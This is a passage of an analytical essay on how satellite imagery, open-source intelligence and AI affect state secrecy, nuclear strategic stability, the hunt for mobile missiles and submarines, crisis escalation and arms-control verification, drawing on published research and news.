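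In the most ambitious attempt at secrecy, the Trump administration has pressed commercial satellite companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, especially in the Middle East, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. The companies comply because the American government is their biggest customer, the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger says in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs, one of the companies, had restored its Middle East images, but by early December companies were limiting them again. The European Union also restricts its own satellite images, with a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank, according to Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026).

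American officials fear that Iran uses the pictures to target US bases, the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reports. Ballinger objects that the same pictures show what American missiles did to schools and homes. They also show American losses. A Washington Post investigation found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American sites, far more than earlier reports had suggested, according to Middle East Eye's *Satellite imagery suggests far more US assets in Middle East hit* (2026).

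The restrictions probably hurt the public more than Iran, which reportedly receives satellite pictures from Russia. They have not stopped journalists from documenting damage. The New York Times identified damage at nine sites linked to the United States by checking pictures published by Iranian outlets against ground video and low-resolution satellite images, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the restrictions made Iranian propaganda a main source of evidence about Iranian strikes. Delaying the release of images by a day or two may still protect aircraft and other forces that move often, because they may have left by the time a picture appears, but it does little to protect fixed sites such as barracks.

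### Decoys and fakes

A state that cannot hide something can mislead observers with decoys and false information. British defense officials reported in 2023 that Russia had painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. The Israeli site Ynet describes the use of dummy targets, AI-altered satellite images and psychological campaigns in the war with Iran.

Decoys work against software for the same reason that rare spies do, because even an accurate program raises many false alarms when real targets are few. Suppose an airfield holds 20 real aircraft and 180 dummies, and a program judges both correctly 90 percent of the time. It would flag 18 real aircraft and 18 dummies, so an attacker who fired one missile at each would waste half of them. Better programs reduce the waste, and so do other sensors, because an aircraft painted on the ground has no warm engine and never receives a fuel truck.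 A convincing decoy therefore needs imitation traffic, which costs more.

Altered images are cheaper but easier to check, if someone can buy a genuine picture of the same place taken on the same day. Restricting genuine images prevents the public from making that check. By restricting them to protect its bases, the United States has made it easier for Iran, or anyone else, to pass off a fake picture of one. Flooding the record with fakes also hurts the state that does it, because fewer people will believe its real pictures.

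### The breach of an open-source system

In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other American agencies discovered that hackers had broken into a system they use to analyze open-source material. The other two were the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report in the Straits Times, cites officials who believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier that year and that was meant to help organizations defend themselves.

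Officials say the hackers reached no classified material, and it is unclear what they took. Some early signs point to China, but investigators have not established who was responsible. The use of Artex is weak evidence of who the hackers were, because anyone has been able to obtain the tool since July.

A stolen record of what analysts searched for could be more valuable than the public information they collected. If they looked up one obscure shipyard 40 times in a week, its owner would know from the record that something there had attracted attention. Repeated searches that found nothing would show what the agencies did not know. A single search for a junior official whom no newspaper had ever mentioned might suggest that the CIA hoped to recruit him or had already done so. A rival could also plant false documents where analysts were sure to look. No published account indicates that the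 hackers obtained search records, so this remains only a risk.

An agency can reduce the risk of revealing what it is looking for by buying a whole dataset and searching its own copy on a classified network. This is harder with a commercial AI model that runs on the company's computers, because the company receives every question. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) warned in *Mind the Gap* that building such models into military systems gives attackers more ways in.

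### Do closed states gain?

Many people expect this transparency to favor closed states. Open states have a free press, published budgets, companies that sell satellite images, and soldiers who post their runs online. China and Russia can read all of this while publishing less themselves. Lawfare concludes from the Iran war that it would be naive to assume only the United States can exploit open and commercial data.

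Closed states can also restrict travel by people who know secrets. Cunliffe writes that Russia has banned over 4 million government, military and security personnel from traveling freely, and that two million employees of its defense ministry need permission to visit about 150 countries. In China, even retired members of the Politburo, the top leadership body, need permission to travel. These rules make it harder to meet a source abroad.

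A state that controls its population needs records about it, and those records include the state's own officers. Bellingcat used files sold by underpaid officials to identify the FSB team that followed Alexei Navalny, and Russia had collected most of those files to watch its own citizens. Even a travel ban on people with access to secrets requires a list of them, and a foreign service that stole the list would learn who they are.

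China's case is similar, though the evidence is weaker. Strider Technologies, an American company that sells research on Chinese espionage, showed Ignatius links between a researcher in the West, a Chinese program for recruiting scientists and a front company for China's Ministry of State Security. Ignatius writes that China has left much of its data unencrypted because the authorities want to spy on their own people. Strider's co-founder Eric Levesque told him that the company had kept its access even as China restricted more data. Levesque had a commercial reason to say this, and one demonstration is not enough to establish how much Chinese data remains readable.

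Openness also has a benefit that leaks do not provide. Souza and colleagues note that public records help a democracy find and correct its own mistakes, so a democratic government that hides or loses those records gives up that benefit while still leaking more than an autocracy. CSIS suggests that intelligence services may have to accept being seen and "learn to fight in the light", which open states have more practice doing.

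Whether closed or open states keep secrets better depends on the kind of secret. Closed states are still better at protecting plans and intentions, because fewer people know them and no journalist can safely ask about them. They are little better at hiding large sites, as the silo fields showed, and Russia, at least, has been worse than its rivals at hiding its officers' identities. Open states reveal more about where their forces are, largely through their own troops and companies, but the Maduro operation suggests that they can still conceal when those forces will act.

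## Strategic stability

States hide some of their nuclear weapons so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. The tools used to trace spies and count parked aircraft could also help find those weapons, and a government that expects to lose them may decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

### Kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, notes that some writers use the term more broadly, for the absence of any military conflict between nuclear powers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes a middle position, that war can still happen under stable conditions, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

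Specialists usually divide strategic stability into parts. First-strike stability exists when no state could gain by trying to destroy another's nuclear weapons in one blow. Crisis stability exists when neither side, even at a tense moment, feels pressure to attack for fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when neither side needs more or better weapons to stay safe.

Strategic stability depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described the main ways of protecting them. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks called mobile launchers. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no mobile launchers, because the public would not accept them on its roads.

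*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives the least that disarming a rival must be worth for a first strike to pay:

value needed = (c + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here p is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and c is the attacker's other losses from striking. If D is 1,000 and c is ignored, a strike with an even chance of working is worthwhile only if disarming the rival is worth at least 1,000. That threshold falls to about 111 when p is 0.9 and about 10 when p is 0.99.

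The formula leaves out the risk of waiting. In a crisis, a leader may think there is some probability q that the rival will attack first and do the same damage D. Striking then looks better than waiting if q is greater than 1 − p, the chance that the strike fails, even if the leader has nothing to gain. A leader who is 90 percent sure of disarming the rival would therefore prefer to strike if they thought the chance of attack was more than 10 percent.

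### Hidden weapons and hidden intentions

Concealing weapons keeps the chance of destroying them in a first strike low, which makes such a strike unattractive to everyone. Concealing intentions, however, tends to make a rival think an attack is more likely, because the rival has to guess, and military planners usually guess the worst. A state can gain from being vague about exactly when it would use nuclear weapons, but no one is safer when a rival wrongly believes that an attack is coming.

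In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which uses the Cold War as a model for rivalry over AI, describes the treaty as a deliberate choice by both superpowers to remain vulnerable.

Secrecy about how many weapons a state has can lead its rivals to build more. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect better satellites to have the same calming effect, since observers who can count a rival's forces are less likely to assume the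 worst. Stability is greatest when rivals know how many weapons a state has but not where they all are. The researchers who found China's silo fields brought rivals somewhat closer to knowing how many weapons China has.

### Searching for a mobile launcher

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile truck, which then drives off at 40 kilometers an hour in an unknown direction. The area it could have reached is a circle:

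area = 3.14 × (speed × time since the sighting)²

A target moving at 40 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometers an hour after it is sighted, but only about 140 square kilometers after ten minutes. Because cutting the delay to a sixth makes the search area 36 times smaller, processing speed, which AI improves, matters more than image sharpness.

The unclassified studies that Winter-Levy describes assume that the attacker would use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area a launcher could have reached since it was sighted. If each warhead destroyed any launcher within three kilometers, and ignoring overlaps, the attacker would need about 180 warheads for a launcher sighted an hour earlier and about five for one sighted ten minutes earlier. Destroying 100 launchers would take about 18,000 warheads in the first case, more than any country has, and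 about 500 in the second.

The area to search is smaller than the circle, because heavy trucks keep to roads and bridges that can bear them. But the searcher must also recognize the truck again, a difficulty the circle leaves out. A sample grant proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, argues that researchers have wrongly played down gaps of tens of minutes in coverage. During each gap, a launcher could travel tens of kilometers unseen, and the search would then have to start over.

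Satellites that take ordinary photographs leave large gaps because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Using a year of weather records, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at the same time in less than 1 percent of hours.

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. Covering it three-quarters of the time would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

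The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each one surveys roughly one-hundredth as much ground as the satellites in the 2007 study. By those figures, the same money buys at most about twice the coverage. Prices are falling, and Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

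An adversary can search for mobile missiles without relying on satellites. Missile trucks travel with guards and often a separate warhead crew, all of whom have to communicate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) pointed out that an adversary could follow such a convoy through hacked security cameras and mobile phone cameras. Fitness-app data might also reveal a crew's habits.

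Ukraine has tried something like this against Russia's Iskander launchers, which carry shorter-range missiles. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's hunt for Russia's ballistic missile launchers*, special forces combine open sources, tips from Russian soldiers in the area and other information to work out where the launchers tend to operate. Hitting one remains difficult, partly because the drones need a live video link deep inside Russia. A state attempting a nuclear first strike would have only one chance, whereas Ukraine can keep trying for years and benefits from every launcher it destroys.

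### Destroying all of them

If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who finds and hits 90 of 100 single-missile launchers should still expect ten missiles in return. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one survives.

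The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Launchers use the same tunnels and follow the same doctrine, and the attacker hunts them with the same satellites and software. If the tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly and a 10 percent chance of failing completely because the defender has found a way to fool it, each launcher still has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to 90 percent. In the other 10 percent of cases, all 100 survive.

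Shared failures make a clean victory much more likely and the worst outcome much worse. They also make attacking each target twice less effective. Two independent attacks that each succeed 90 percent of the time would together succeed 99 percent of the time, but if both use the same wrong location, the second adds nothing. An attacker would need to know how the failures are related, and it could learn this only from a full rehearsal against a defender who was really trying to hide.

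### Lieber and Press against Geist

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that the world had entered a "new era of counterforce," or attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that states have protected their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building many weapons. Improved accuracy has made hardening less effective. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017.

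If warheads succeed or fail independently, two such warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would destroy all the silos about 13 percent of the time, and three would do so about 82 percent of the time. These figures assume that the government under attack does not launch its missiles as soon as it detects the incoming warheads.

Lieber and Press think better sensors are now making it harder to protect nuclear weapons by hiding them. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because each cut leaves an attacker with fewer targets while its conventional weapons and sensors keep improving. They think powerful states should still be able to protect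 their arsenals, while weaker ones will struggle.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, takes nearly the opposite view of AI in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews his reasons. Some of the information an attacker collects will be wrong, and some will be planted. Deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Each new piece of information also has to be reconciled with all the others, and the computation required can grow faster than any computer can keep up with.

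The computational argument is the weaker of the two. As Lin notes, it applies to the worst case, and ordinary battlefields may be much easier. Commanders also rarely need a perfect answer. An approximate list of launcher locations would be good enough for Ukraine's drone pilots, but a first strike leaves so little room for error that an approximate list could be fatal.

Geist's stronger point is that the defender can respond by disguising its trucks. It knows them better than the attacker does, and it can use AI to design disguises and its own sensors to test them. Karadeniz (2025), in another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which use AI to create uncertainty for the enemy, one of the book's most inventive ideas. Fetter and Sankaran suggest, for example, that generative AI could produce radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters for each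 real one.

Disguise can also make a real weapon look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a missile launcher that looked like a common articulated truck. Even with the highest-resolution satellite pictures, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet roads. In a war the defender could also use disguises that it had never shown in peacetime, so nobody could have trained recognition software on them.

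Past experience is a reason for caution about predictions of total visibility. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, expected that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth." In 2026, Russia still fires at Kyiv from mobile Iskander launchers.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much certainty an attacker needs. Hiding nuclear weapons can become steadily harder, as Lieber and Press say, while a disarming strike remains extremely risky, as Geist's argument implies. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who go further, arguing that even a vulnerable arsenal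 deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

### An attack without warning

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the engineer and blogger Govind Pimpale challenges the assumption that defenders will be hiding. Pimpale points out that in peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons whose locations are known, and most submarines are in port. An attacker who struck without warning would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders had decided what to do.

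The plan needs a nearly perfect missile defense to stop whatever survives. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the success rate of each at 55 percent. His scenario requires thousands of cheap new interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. He thinks that a country with a large lead in AI could build this within two to five years and respond to countermeasures faster than the other side could invent them.

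Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, with AI doing most programming. That is arriving earlier than he assumed, so software may not slow this plan down. The interceptors would still need factories, rockets and tests, and he acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace. Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would also be hard to hide, though Pimpale suggests disguising a different system, nuclear weapons in orbit, as something like a space data center.

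Defenders may be slow as well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. A sudden advance could leave such weapons exposed for years. But Lalwani and Winter-Levy list responses that need no advanced technology, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving. Sending more trucks out of their garrisons would immediately undo much of the advantage Pimpale describes, but would bring its own risks.

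### Submarines

In recent work, specialists are much more confident that missile submarines can stay hidden than that truck-mounted missiles can. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own sound, improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

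In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects submarine-based nuclear forces to stay reliable for at least 20 years. Submarines have become quieter and the sea noisier, so the distance at which passive sonar can hear them seems to be shrinking despite better software. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other.

Geography also affects how well submarines can hide. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect as they leave port, so their navies keep them in nearby seas, protected by ships, aircraft and mines. New sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home than in distant waters, so Stefanick expects them to help defenders first. Satellites don't change this much because, according to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving slowly at a depth of 100 meters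 makes no detectable waves on the surface.

Other forecasts are more pessimistic. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, found that hiding submarines might become impossible by the 2050s, and an article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that the oceans may become transparent in the 2030s. The South China Morning Post reported that in August 2025 engineers at a Chinese helicopter institute published a design for an AI system that they wrote could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that the announcement was psychological warfare.

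Even if the 5 percent figure is accurate, an attacker still has a serious problem. If ten submarines were at sea and each had a 5 percent chance of escaping, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one escaped. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. According to Lieber and Press, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 study that found a new American missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No American president used these advantages, but Soviet leaders seem to have worried most about an American attack in 1983.

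### How the fear of being found changes behavior

Tracking technology can destabilize a crisis even if it isn't good enough for a first strike. A state that doubts its launchers can hide may disperse them early, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who sees the trucks preparing to leave may be tempted to hit them in their garrisons. Dispersal makes the owner safer but also looks like preparation for war. When only satellites passing a few times a day could see it, there was a fair chance nobody would notice until it was over.

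A frightened state can also decide to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better location intelligence would push all nuclear powers toward this posture and make them take ambiguous signs more seriously. Horowitz adds that a government might give local commanders advance authority to fire, or automate part of the warning process.

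That software would have to learn from simulations, because there is no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz recalls that in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signaled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted a highly regarded AI system might not have doubted its warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people are especially prone to defer in this way under stress.

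Horowitz therefore expects a state's confidence in its second-strike forces to determine how dangerously it uses AI, because a state that feels secure will have little reason to automate. He acknowledges that there is still too little evidence to test this. He lists China, the United States, Britain and France as having said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons, but he does not list Russia.

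Better tracking will probably damage arms-race stability first. A government cannot wait until it knows whether a rival's tracking system works, so it builds more missiles, more decoys or more unusual weapons in advance. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, would avoid missile defenses. Conventional forces face the same pressure. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether new American launchers in the Pacific could survive Chinese surveillance.

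### Oleg Gordievsky and the 1983 war scare

In 1981 Soviet leaders ordered Operation RYAN, a search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. KGB officers in London had to watch for such things as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. In 1982 the KGB posted Oleg Gordievsky, who had secretly worked for Britain's MI6 since 1974, to London, where he saw the instructions Moscow sent its officers abroad.

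RYAN was in effect a poor open-source warning system. Gordievsky reported that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported signs of one anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then read the reports as evidence. The Soviet Union also built a computer program, which *Out of the Loop Again* calls VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that rehearsed the move to nuclear war. According to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations during the exercise that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue. MI6 passed his reporting to Washington. In January 1984 President Reagan gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow, and he later wrote that he was surprised that many Soviet leaders had genuinely feared the United States.

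Gordievsky's information did not stop a launch, and much of it had its effect after the Able Archer exercise ended. Reagan also had other reasons to change his tone. Historians dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. The CIA estimated in 1984 that they did not see a real danger of imminent war, but a 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that American analysts had been too quick to dismiss signs of Soviet fear.

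The narrower case for Gordievsky's importance is strong. American satellites and listening posts could detect Soviet aircraft going on alert, but the alert might have been a bluff or preparation for an attack. Soviet officials said publicly that they feared the United States, but Washington could discount that as propaganda. Gordievsky reported what those officials told one another in private. He showed Washington that Moscow's q in the earlier formula was higher than it had supposed, so exercises and harsh speeches carried risks that Western officials had not seen.

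Sources could also calm the other side. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany inside NATO headquarters, has said he told his handlers in 1983 that no attack was coming. An official reassurance from NATO would have meant little in Moscow, since a government planning an attack would have said the same.

If human sources like these become rare, governments will rely more on indicators, and AI can gather far more of them than officers counting lit windows could. Most alarms would be false because nuclear attacks are so rare. A program that was wrong on only one day in 1,000 would raise about 37 false alarms in a century, and there might be no real attack for it to detect. Software built to look for signs of an attack would also be biased toward reporting them, as KGB officers were by their incentives. It can detect that a ministry's car park is full at midnight, but a person inside the ministry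 may know that the staff are working on the budget.

Spies can also worsen a crisis by passing on rumors or planted stories, and catching one can damage relations at a bad time. The KGB recalled Gordievsky to Moscow in 1985 and interrogated him, and MI6 smuggled him out of the country that summer.

### Exposure and escalation

In October 1962 President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on a Tuesday and announced their discovery the following Monday. In those six days his advisers, who had initially preferred air strikes, moved toward a naval blockade. He later settled the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

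Kennedy had six days to deliberate in secret after learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but a president today might not. Fetter and Sankaran report that the company Planet photographs the whole Earth daily at a resolution of about four meters and can photograph chosen places about six times a day in much finer detail. A graduate student could find the missile sites, and reporters would be asking within hours what the government meant to do. Public evidence can force leaders to respond when they could otherwise have held back, because doing nothing would make them look weak to voters and allies. It also makes it harder for rivals to ignore each other's covert fighting, as they have sometimes tacitly agreed to do, and to make concessions that are possible only in private.

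Amateurs can also be wrong. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people online claimed that Indian strikes had hit a nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. Satellite pictures can show a crater but not what is inside a hill. India denied hitting the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. The Arms Control Association nevertheless counts an Indian attack on nuclear weapons infrastructure among the war's events.

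A false report is more dangerous if it enters a military's own systems. Khlaaf and colleagues cite the defense contractor Primer Technologies, which advertises software that reads open-source material and writes targeting reports automatically. They consider such material notoriously error-prone. A mistaken post could then reach a commander as a line in an official-looking report, with no indication that its source was a stranger's guess.

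Open evidence can ease alarm as well as cause it. On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing an American official, reported that Russian missiles had struck Poland, a NATO member. Within hours, people online had matched photographs of the wreckage to an S-300, an air defense missile that Ukraine fires at incoming Russian missiles. Russia has S-300s too, so the photographs alone could not show who had fired it, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders said the cause was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor.

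In that case, a respected news agency carried an official's false report, and amateurs helped correct it. Public evidence also gave Polish leaders a reason for restraint that their voters could check. In a slower crisis, daily pictures of empty railheads and parked bombers can reassure a nervous government in a way that an adversary's promises cannot. Such pictures also support arms control monitoring.

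Whether exposure calms or inflames a crisis depends largely on how much time there is to check the facts. Correcting the story from Przewodów took most of a day, which was fast enough because nobody was about to fire. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and volunteers will not resolve a false radar alarm in that time. Open evidence can help most in the days before, when leaders are deciding whether to disperse their launchers. Even then, people need satellite images to check, and American limits on images of conflict zones block access during the crises in which a false alarm would do the most harm.

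## Verification of agreements

Satellite images can help a government check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Arms control specialists distinguish between monitoring, which is gathering evidence about what a party is doing, and verification, which is judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping its agreement. Better sensors and software improve monitoring, but verification also depends on how much doubt a government will accept.

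In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspectors who could visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, partly over this gap, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

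### National technical means and inspections

A state can monitor an agreement with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which treaties call national technical means. It can also send inspectors if the other side lets them in. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on both. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and told each other when anything changed, and inspectors visited a limited number of sites to check the lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, "Type One" inspections covered sites with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the missiles and check a single one more closely. "Type Two" inspections covered sites with only undeployed weapons.

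Monitoring from outside works only if the other side does not interfere with the satellites. Gleason (2020) dates the formal ban on such interference to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Later treaties repeated the ban, including New START, which expired in February 2026.

Governments verify agreements with the same tools they use to gather intelligence. *The technology of verification*, a 1985 chapter from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the instruments as "exactly the same" as those of military and political intelligence. Human sources are also among these tools, since a shipyard worker who passes on construction plans is also reporting on compliance with a naval treaty.

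### When cheating does not pay

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats without detection and loses L if the other side catches it, both measured against keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. That is less than zero when:

p > G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 25 percent, so monitoring that detects 30 percent of violations is good enough. The threshold rises quickly when the assumptions change.

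| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| G = 1 and L = 3 | 25% |
| The gain from cheating is 9 instead of 1 | 75% |
| Half of the detected violations go unpunished, and the cheater keeps its gain | 50% |
| Honest states also suffer the punishment 10 percent of the time, by mistake | 32.5% |

The gain from hiding weapons depends on how many the agreement allows. A dozen hidden bombs matter far more if both sides have promised to keep none than if each may keep a hundred. Coe and Vaynman (2019) therefore conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a total ban needs much closer monitoring than a high limit.

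Skeptics of arms control are most doubtful that violations will be punished. NIPP (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, better monitoring may not help. With the figures above, a state that expects punishment for fewer than one in four detected violations would gain by cheating even if the other side detected them all.

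Detection also has to come before the cheater finishes the project. If spies have a 10 percent chance each year of noticing a secret project, they have a 41 percent chance of noticing a battleship that takes five years to build, but less than a 3 percent chance of noticing a project that takes three months.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control agreements can work even when monitoring is far from perfect, so their rarity is puzzling. Coe and Vaynman think the main reason is that monitoring reveals more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help someone attack it.

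In a model of arms control, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it over many rounds of bargaining. An agreement meets the transparency requirement if the monitoring state sees enough to make cheating unattractive. It meets the security requirement if that state does not see so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, the two states cannot agree, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

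A state can avoid the trade-off if it sees enough from outside, because the agreement then needs no inspections. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the two sides could add inspections until detection was nearly certain. Their model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false accusation, whereas real intelligence services sometimes accuse honest states.

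They test the idea on negotiations that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

| What states tried to limit | Could rivals see enough from outside? | Would inspections have exposed other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Inspections were unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | Yes | No agreement |
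| American and Soviet long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Inspections were unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because they moved on trucks | Yes | No agreement |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Less, after a redesign | A ban with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programs, 1990s | No | Yes | No lasting agreement, then war |

Spies and newspapers monitored compliance with the naval limits. Battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one soon. It opposed inspections of other forces, partly because they would have shown how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

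In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

The Iraqi case shows how espionage can both help and ruin verification. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But the CIA had put its own people into inspection teams, and it reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were plotting a coup. To confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces and question the office that both hid the weapons programs and ran his personal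 security. Saddam obstructed them, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although he had suspended the programs by 1996. The United States invaded in 2003.

The trade-off depends on politics as well as technology. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1980s largely because its political leaders decided that their generals were trying to avoid embarrassment rather than protect military secrets. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarizes a 2026 book in which Vaynman gives more weight to politics, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

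### Better monitoring and better spying

According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021), new technology can affect this trade-off by changing how much a state can see without the other side's help, how convincingly a monitor can limit what it learns, and how easily a cheater can hide.

AI and open sources help most in verifying agreements when the relevant activity is visible from outside. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces, but in 1972 they agreed on similar limits because satellites had improved. Software that counts aircraft in commercial satellite images could give states without spy satellites a similar ability to verify agreements.

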